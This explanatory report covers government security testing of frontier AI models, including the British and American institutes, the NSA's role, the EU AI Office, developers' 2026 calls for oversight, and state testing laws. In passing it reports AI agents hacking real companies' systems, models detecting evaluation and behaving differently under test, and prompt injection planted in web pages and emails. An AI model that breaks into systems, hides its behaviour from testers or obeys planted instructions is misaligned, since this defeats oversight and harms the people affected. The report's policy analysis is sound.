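# Government Security Testing of Advanced AI: Why It Is Asked For, How It Works and What Is Published

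## What government AI security testing is and who does it

In government security testing of advanced AI, public bodies examine the most capable AI models to find out whether the models could help people mount cyberattacks or make weapons, or could act outside their operators' control. The practice in its present form dates from autumn 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do it. Both institutes have since changed their names and, to differing degrees, their missions. An American intelligence agency has also begun to assess models, and the European Union has given one of its offices the legal power to demand models for examination.

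### Models, agents and what a test looks for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Newer models keep overtaking older ones, so any list of the models a government wants to examine soon goes out of date. European law, in the definitions that accompany the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, reserves the term "general-purpose" for models of "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that helps a student with organic chemistry may also help a poisoner, so a tester cannot infer the dangers of such a model from any single intended use.

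An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. It uses the same kind of model as a chatbot, but the software around the model is different. A text-only chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, a program carries out any command in the model's output and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop runs until the task is finished or someone stops it.

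That loop changes the security problem. A chatbot can explain a software flaw, but its user must still write the attack code, get it onto the target machine and work out why it failed the first time. An agent can do much of this itself, so the attacker needs less skill. Agents also read material that their users didn't write, such as web pages and emails, where an outsider can plant instructions for the agent to follow. And an agent's mistakes, such as sending a message or deleting a file in error, take effect before anyone reviews them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) linked growing public anxiety to "mounting reports about out-of-control artificial intelligence agents".

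A security evaluation is a structured test of whether a model could enable serious harm (a cyberattack, a weapon, a loss of human control) and of how well its protections hold. Evaluators look at three things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

One thing testers measure is capability, meaning what the model can do when nothing holds it back. They set it tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a piece of software, and record how far it gets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in such tests that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Other tests measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model than without it. The method is still unsettled, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology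 (NIST) is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift. A model that completes a task has the ability, but failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little computing time. They therefore put much effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do.

Testers separately assess safeguards, the measures meant to stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. They do this by trying to get the model to give that help anyway. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out AISI's job, described the safeguards of the time as "unable to prevent determined actors from misusing today's AI systems". Safeguards offer much less protection for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone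 can download, run and modify, because a user with some skill can remove them. The danger such a model poses therefore depends largely on its capabilities.

Evaluators also study how a model behaves when left to itself. The UK government listed deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene. It grouped these as "abilities and tendencies", but a model may have the ability to deceive its operator without the tendency to do so, and only a test that gives it the opportunity will reveal the tendency. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of AI oversight arrangements, notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. This damages behavioural tests most, because they are meant to show how a model acts when nobody is testing it.

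### The steps of a government test

A public body that wants to examine a developer's new model first needs some authority to ask, which can come from a law, an executive order or an agreement with the developer. It then needs access, which can mean an ordinary customer account or a special version of the model with the safeguards switched off. Access can come weeks before release or only afterwards. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

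Once testers have access to the model, they design the test. They choose tasks that resemble the harm they fear, supply the tools, and decide how much computing time to use. They also have to run the test safely. An agent that is good at breaking into networks might break into a real one, so testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can try attacks without touching real systems. This work requires money for computers and for people who understand both AI and the danger in question, such as malware or nerve agents.

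The testers usually report their results privately first, to the developer, who can fix a weak safeguard before release, and perhaps to those who defend the systems at risk. Publication comes last, if at all, because a detailed account of how a model helps attackers may also help attackers. Problems at an early step affect the later ones. Even excellent chemists can do little with a model that arrives two days before its launch. If the results of a thorough test are never published, the public cannot use them to judge the model or the testers.

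### The main bodies

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, came first. It opened at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Michelle Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that it replaced the short-lived Frontier AI Taskforce. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its work consisted of evaluating models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The evaluations were to cover misuse, safeguards, loss of control and effects on society, including bias and harm to democracy.

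In February 2025 Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work alongside the Home Office. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", which was fairly accurate, since three of the four original subjects survived. AISI has also continued some work on the fourth, publishing a large study of how chatbots persuade people. In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from,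 open or closed", and that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff.

The American counterpart, which has had three names, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced it in the week that the British institute opened and placed it inside NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency. The institute was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. Its mandate supported an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded on his first day back in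 office.

In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it six tasks. These include reaching voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also look for backdoors in foreign adversaries' systems, track international competition in AI, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The named risks did not include loss of control, which AISI had treated as a subject in its own right since 2023.

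Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a new name for the same core mission. The task list supports Carvao's view, since three of the six tasks concern foreign rivals or foreign regulators and nothing in the 2023 announcement resembles them. Testing continued, however, and NIST lists evaluations of several Chinese models from after the change, as well as joint work with AISI.

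The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This report uses CAISSI for the centre under all three names. Only the wording changed. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word that of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order also left existing legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. More seriously, by November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

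The word "security" means slightly different things in British and American government documents. The British government uses it for grave harms that people might do with AI, and some that AI might do by itself. In the US, the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes a shift from safety to security, but its example of a security concern is protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. It uses "safety" for concerns such as aligning AI with human values.

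The US National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, is a newer evaluator. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of several kinds of risk, while the NSA's classified benchmark covers only hacking. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency's deputy director wanted access to all AI models but would not name the companies taking part.

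The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model to check whether the provider is obeying the law, when documents alone do not settle the question, or to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks. These extend well beyond security to include risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Office can appoint outside experts to test models. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include ordering corrective measures and fining a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

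### Who regulates and who only tests

The EU AI Office is a regulator, but AISI is not. In AISI's founding paper, the UK government said the institute would not regulate, label systems as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. CAISI is not a regulator either. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick on the appeal of having a place to ask whether anyone has checked a model, and he adds that "we're not going to regulate it".

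A definition of accountability that Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens shows most clearly how the two kinds of body differ. Under this definition, someone must be able to see what the accountable party does, make that party justify it, and impose consequences if the justification falls short. A testing institute can do the first, and perhaps some of the second when it puts its findings to a developer, but it cannot impose consequences. Rost contrasts this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which can recall an AI-based medical device, require new labelling or withdraw permission to sell it.

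The NSA's role is harder to classify. The executive order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, and developers share their models voluntarily. But Breaking Defense (2026) observed that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the outcome. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". As a description of the law, this goes too far, but a developer might understandably feel that way in a year when the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service records.

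Safety testing is more settled for cars than for AI. ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, then analyses the data and shares it with the public. The same agency sets national safety standards, and manufacturers may not sell new cars that break them. No score in an AISI or CAISI evaluation will by itself keep an AI model off the market.

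Access to the product is also different. Anyone with enough money can buy a car and crash it, but an unreleased frontier model is kept on its developer's computers, and officials can access it only on terms the developer or the law allows. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download the weights. CAISSI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which its Chinese developer Z.ai had released in June 2026.

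## Why developers and others ask governments to oversee powerful AI

In June 2026, two companies that build frontier models published plans asking the US government to oversee them more closely. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its plan on 2 June, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its plan on 10 June. Critics accuse both companies of asking for oversight for commercial reasons. That may be partly true, but their arguments could still be sound, and people with no models to sell have made similar ones.

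### OpenAI on who should decide

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that elected governments should set the pace of AI development, rather than any single laboratory, company or interest group. To do this, governments need good information about what models can do and how well society could cope. The argument holds even if companies judge risk well. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the patients are harmed, and they had no say in the model's release.

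OpenAI accepts only part of this argument. It wants the government to examine the most capable models before release, but each developer would still decide whether to release its own. Public bodies would learn more about the pace of AI but would not control it, unless legislators later used the information to pass stronger laws.

OpenAI also argues that the government has resources no company can reproduce, including classified intelligence, experts on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. A developer that hires virologists still can't read intelligence reports on which groups are trying to make a pathogen and where they are stuck. Testers who know that can set more realistic tasks. But these resources belong to many agencies, and the centre that OpenAI wants to do the testing, which was still called CAISI in June, is part of a measurement agency.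 OpenAI asks policymakers to give the centre classified computing and to have the security agencies lend it staff and data, so the government would still have to build the tester OpenAI describes.

The blueprint focuses most on recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. OpenAI sees early signs of this in today's systems and warns that policymakers have little idea how far it has gone. Public information about it comes largely from the companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in early June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. That figure is hard to interpret because a company could automate much of its routine programming without producing new models any faster.

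Testing a model just before release wouldn't fill this gap, because a developer can use the model internally long before selling it. OpenAI therefore proposes periodic outside assessments of internal use as well. This is the most convincing part of its case, because a government can hire weapons experts, but only a handful of companies hold the evidence about how AI is changing AI research, and officials will see it only if someone gives them access.

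### Anthropic on the limits of self-assessment

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had previously asked for much less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that the company could foresee in 2023 and 2024 that models might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have required the wrong things. Drawing on Anthropic's own experience, he writes that when safety requirements are fixed in a list, the ones that matter very little can take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Laws are also much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, so that later laws could draw on the evidence.

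Amodei now thinks this evidence exists. He mainly cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic revealed in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that accompanied the essay, the model found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei concludes that governments should treat frontier models much as they treat aircraft, with compulsory technical testing and the power to keep unsafe models out of service.

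In the framework published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) states that "Self-assessment is not enough." A developer that assesses itself chooses the tests, interprets the results and profits if it decides the model is safe. Disclosure helps outsiders criticise that decision but gives nobody the power to change it. California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose what their models can do, but neither law lets a regulator halt a release.

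Mythos is good evidence about cyberattacks because software maintainers can check whether a reported flaw is real. It is much weaker evidence about the other dangers on Anthropic's list. Amodei says only that he believes biological risks may come soon and that serious risks from autonomous AI may follow soon after.

Mythos is an odd example of self-regulation failing, since Anthropic chose not to release the model widely. It gave access to a few operators of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to helping them fix their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* answers this objection better than Anthropic does, by arguing that no regulator could have required that caution and that the next company to build such a model might release it to everyone or publish its weights. There were also reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos despite the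 limited release. On this view, the case for a law would be just as strong even if Anthropic behaved well throughout.

### Why one company finds it hard to slow down alone

Both companies also point to competition. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them had signed by the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but they don't ask for a pause.

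To see how the pressure works, suppose developers A and B each have a new model and must choose between testing it thoroughly, which takes months, and releasing it at once. The invented scores below show how each developer would value each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A scores 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A scores 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both rush and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example of a collective action problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell and others, uses the same idea to describe competition on safety. Lawfare quotes the paper in an article on whether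 laboratories may lawfully agree to pause.

A rule can change the scores by penalizing developers that skip the tests. If the penalty is *F* and the regulator catches a violation with probability *p*, the average penalty for rushing is *pF*. Testing becomes the better choice when *pF* is greater than 1, which is what a developer gains by rushing. A penalty slightly above 1 is enough if the regulator catches every violation, but it must exceed 4, the whole prize for rushing alone, if the regulator catches one in four.

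This makes a testing requirement much easier to enforce than a limit on the speed of research. Model releases are public, so a regulator would seldom miss a developer that skipped a compulsory test, but training happens out of sight. In a passage quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic warned that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that a company or country that continued in secret could take the lead. However, a testing requirement also achieves less, because if the law makes both developers test but lets them release a model that does badly, as OpenAI proposes, they face the same temptation again once they have the results.

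The rule must also apply to every serious rival, and American law has limited reach in China. In AISI's comparison, which covered only cyber tasks, two Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that roughly reflects the overall lead, a few weeks of testing would use up a small part of it, while a year-long pause would use up all of it. In September Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, which is plausible for a short delay.

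The example also assumes that developers would rather test together than rush together. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or expects the first to release to take the whole market, may not share that preference, and the law would then force it to test against its will. But if an accident would do a developer enough damage, rushing alone may be worth less than 3. Each developer would then be content to test as long as it trusted the others to do the same, and public promises might be enough.

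Some recent events support the more hopeful reading. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems in July, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic did something similar. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for legislation before acting on safety. Pausing after an accident shows that a company can slow down alone for a while, but not that it will keep doing so while a rival takes its customers.

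US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which can make it hard for companies to go further together. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint safety testing. A law that requires testing removes this difficulty because companies would test to comply with the law and would need no agreement among themselves.

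### Legislators, departing staff and the public

Members of both US parties have asked for federal rules. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity, in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework, which OpenAI has praised. In September, the lead sponsors of three state frontier safety laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which described recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies as a warning shot.

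The year's most widely noticed warning came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he quit the industry in September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, then asked for a national testing law. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. On 29 September he announced voluntary commitments by the industry, including outside safety assessments, instead of new federal rules.

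Most Americans want firmer oversight of AI, according to two national surveys from that autumn. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, taken in late September with a margin of error of 3.5 points. A large majority wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development, and 81 percent put safety before innovation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

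The polls are less clear about what people would give up for testing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, while slightly under half of AP-NORC respondents rated competition with China as highly important. Differences in question wording may explain much of the gap. Neither result shows what respondents would choose if they believed testing would make the US lose its lead. Quinnipiac did its interviews about two weeks after Coxon's resignation, when AI risk was getting heavy news coverage. The results are good evidence that the public wants independent checks, but they do not show whether it would prefer that the Commerce Department's centre, the NSA or a private auditor do them.

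### Would testing rules protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one company in it, shapes regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" and was harming start-ups.

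Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, after leaving his post. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he compared a testing agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and said strict rules would suit Anthropic because few others could easily comply with them.

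The mechanism he describes is real. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs security staff, outside evaluators and lawyers whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but about 0.03 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August.

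Anthropic's main reply is that its proposal exempts small companies. The obligations would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test covers rich laboratories that have nothing to sell yet. Amodei says the company tries hard to write proposals that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller competitors.

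Most ordinary start-ups build products on other companies' models and would never come near the threshold, so the claim that the framework would crush them is wrong. But a company could cross the threshold while earning less than a hundredth of what Anthropic earns, and the burden would be much heavier for a challenger of that size than for Anthropic.

Developers of open-weight models have a better complaint. Under Anthropic's proposal, officials would consider the danger of a model as deployed, with its safeguards in place. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can pass by adding filters and monitoring accounts, but users can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are published. An open model could therefore fail where an equally capable closed one passed. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei in September of making a case for stopping open source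 and concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic says, in a statement quoted by Willison, that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and Amodei wants rules that leave room for them. Still, assessing models with their safeguards in place would favour companies like Anthropic, whatever Anthropic intends. Whether that is justified depends on how dangerous a highly capable open model would be.

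Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates. Restaurants must obey food safety law, and big chains probably find this easier than small ones do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where training a leading model already costs so much that only a few companies try.

### Preemption and the companies' records

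OpenAI proposes a bargain in which Congress would create a federal framework for frontier safety, with the Commerce Department's centre as its main testing body, and would then preempt state laws on the same risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that states lack the classified access and technical staff to judge national security risks. He adds that a patchwork of state laws would be confusing and would divert money from safety, especially at small companies. He also praises California, New York and Illinois for having aligned their frontier laws. If they have, the patchwork is still mostly a future concern, and preemption would mainly protect developers against stricter state laws later.

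In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI policy, called the plan a serious starting point but worried about what states would get in return. Congress might weaken laws that were already compromises, the penalties might be too small to matter to a large company, and the administration might enforce the laws selectively or not at all. If preemption covered every frontier risk and Congress never acted again, nobody could fill the gaps.

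Anthropic sets stricter conditions. It opposes federal preemption of state law unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, under its proposal, federal law would displace state law only on the specific functions it had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk. Complying with federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability, but it would let federal law displace state law over a broader area.

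The two companies have differed in a similar way in the past. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's transparency law, SB 53, before it passed, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with" the law, and now recommends it as part of the foundation for federal legislation. But Anthropic has not supported every strict proposal. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a more demanding California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Silicon Valley companies have also funded the other side of the debate. In autumn 2025, Gizmodo cited a report that they had put more than $100 million into political committees promoting AI, compared with $910,000 in recent lobbying by Anthropic. Mowshowitz said he would welcome OpenAI's new position if the committees it supports adopted it too.

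Anthropic supports government blocking powers, but it objected to an order it received within three days of Amodei's essay. The administration told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that officials acted after discovering that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers. It argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted by LBC. The objection is consistent with Anthropic's framework, which would allow such orders only for listed violations and let developers challenge them in court. But it also suggests that developers who support blocking powers in principle will often dispute their use.

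### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think the warnings are a sales technique, because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in 2026 to sell shares to the public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's June call for a way to pause AI was genuine, and said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

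Amodei replies that people worry about AI because the risks are real. The investor Gavin Baker makes the opposite complaint from Giansiracusa. He says Amodei's warnings are turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. If the warnings are advertising, they are not working well on the public, since 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents did not trust the leaders of AI companies. They may work better on a bank's security department, which could well want a model that its maker considers too dangerous for general release.

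Outside testing can help show whether a company's model can hack into a power station, which can't be judged from the company's motives. It can reveal exaggerated dangers as well as hidden ones. A developer that exaggerated its warnings to impress customers would therefore risk exposure by asking for public tests, provided the testers were competent and free to publish their findings.

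## What role government would play: adviser, examiner or gatekeeper

Proposals for public oversight of frontier models differ mainly in how much power they give the state. A public body with the least power only reads the reports developers send it. A stronger one can test models itself and give advice, decide which private auditors are fit to inspect a developer, or penalise a developer that breaks the rules. The strongest can block a release. Laws and proposals mix these powers. Illinois, for example, will be able to seek fines from a developer but not test its models, while OpenAI wants CAISSI to test the leading models without being able to block their release.

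### Reports to state governments

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, but only California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Large developers must register there from January 2027 but need not publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three laws, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

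All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they do if it is. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours in any of the three if somebody is in imminent danger.

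These duties depend on a definition of catastrophic risk that is much the same in each state. It covers only the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon counts even if a person directs the work, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. A model that made a mediocre hacker very good could therefore fall outside the definition, although AISI and CAISI test for that kind of help.

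State officials mostly read what developers send them, but in New York they can also write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for the state's Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office inside the department will hold the rulemaking power. New York could therefore make its requirements more specific without passing another law.

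The fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million, and New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. In August, Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit by a state attorney general might still embarrass a company that wants to sell its models to banks.

Illinois goes further than the other two by bringing in private auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving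 it.

The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act, which includes following its own framework. But the developer sets the danger thresholds in that framework, so a developer that chose a lax threshold and kept to it would pass. The state also does not certify auditors or assign them to companies.

The public will learn little from the incident reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed version of the bill (a text from before final passage), exempts them from freedom of information requests. From 2029, officials would send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year. The same text bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in Illinois unless it has registered and paid a fee. This is a limited power to block models, since it depends on registration and payment rather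 than on how dangerous the model is.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government has asked for less than the states have. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

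None of the four layers includes a report to a public body, so the government would have an even smaller role than Illinois does. The Accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

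The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some after a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the audit has not started.

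Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. The text closest to the companies' proposals is *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June. Its definition of AI covers any system that can learn from experience and improve its performance when exposed to data. That would include an ordinary spam filter, so any duties meant for frontier developers need a much narrower test. Congress was also negotiating a deal to pair preemption of state AI laws with online safety legislation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A narrower bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to export-controlled technology. It has become relevant to frontier models because the department has already acted as if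 it had that power.

### OpenAI's design: compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI proposes making CAISSI an examiner in stages. Congress would first make the centre permanent and give it money, staff and legal authority. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. Once CAISSI had enough expertise and capacity, the law would require developers to submit their most capable models before public release.

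CAISSI would then assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the system as the developer plans to release it. It would recommend changes, but OpenAI says CAISSI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The law would also define how much a model must change before it needs another evaluation, so that developers could release small updates without starting again.

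The duty to publish is the main reason developers would take CAISSI's advice seriously. If CAISSI found that a model's filters were easy to bypass and recommended a delay, a developer that released the model anyway would have to say so publicly. Customers might hesitate, and if someone then used the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers would have written evidence that the developer knew of the weakness. However, OpenAI puts the duty to publish on the developer and does not say whether CAISSI could publish its own account. If it could not, readers would have to rely on the developer to describe its own bad result fairly.

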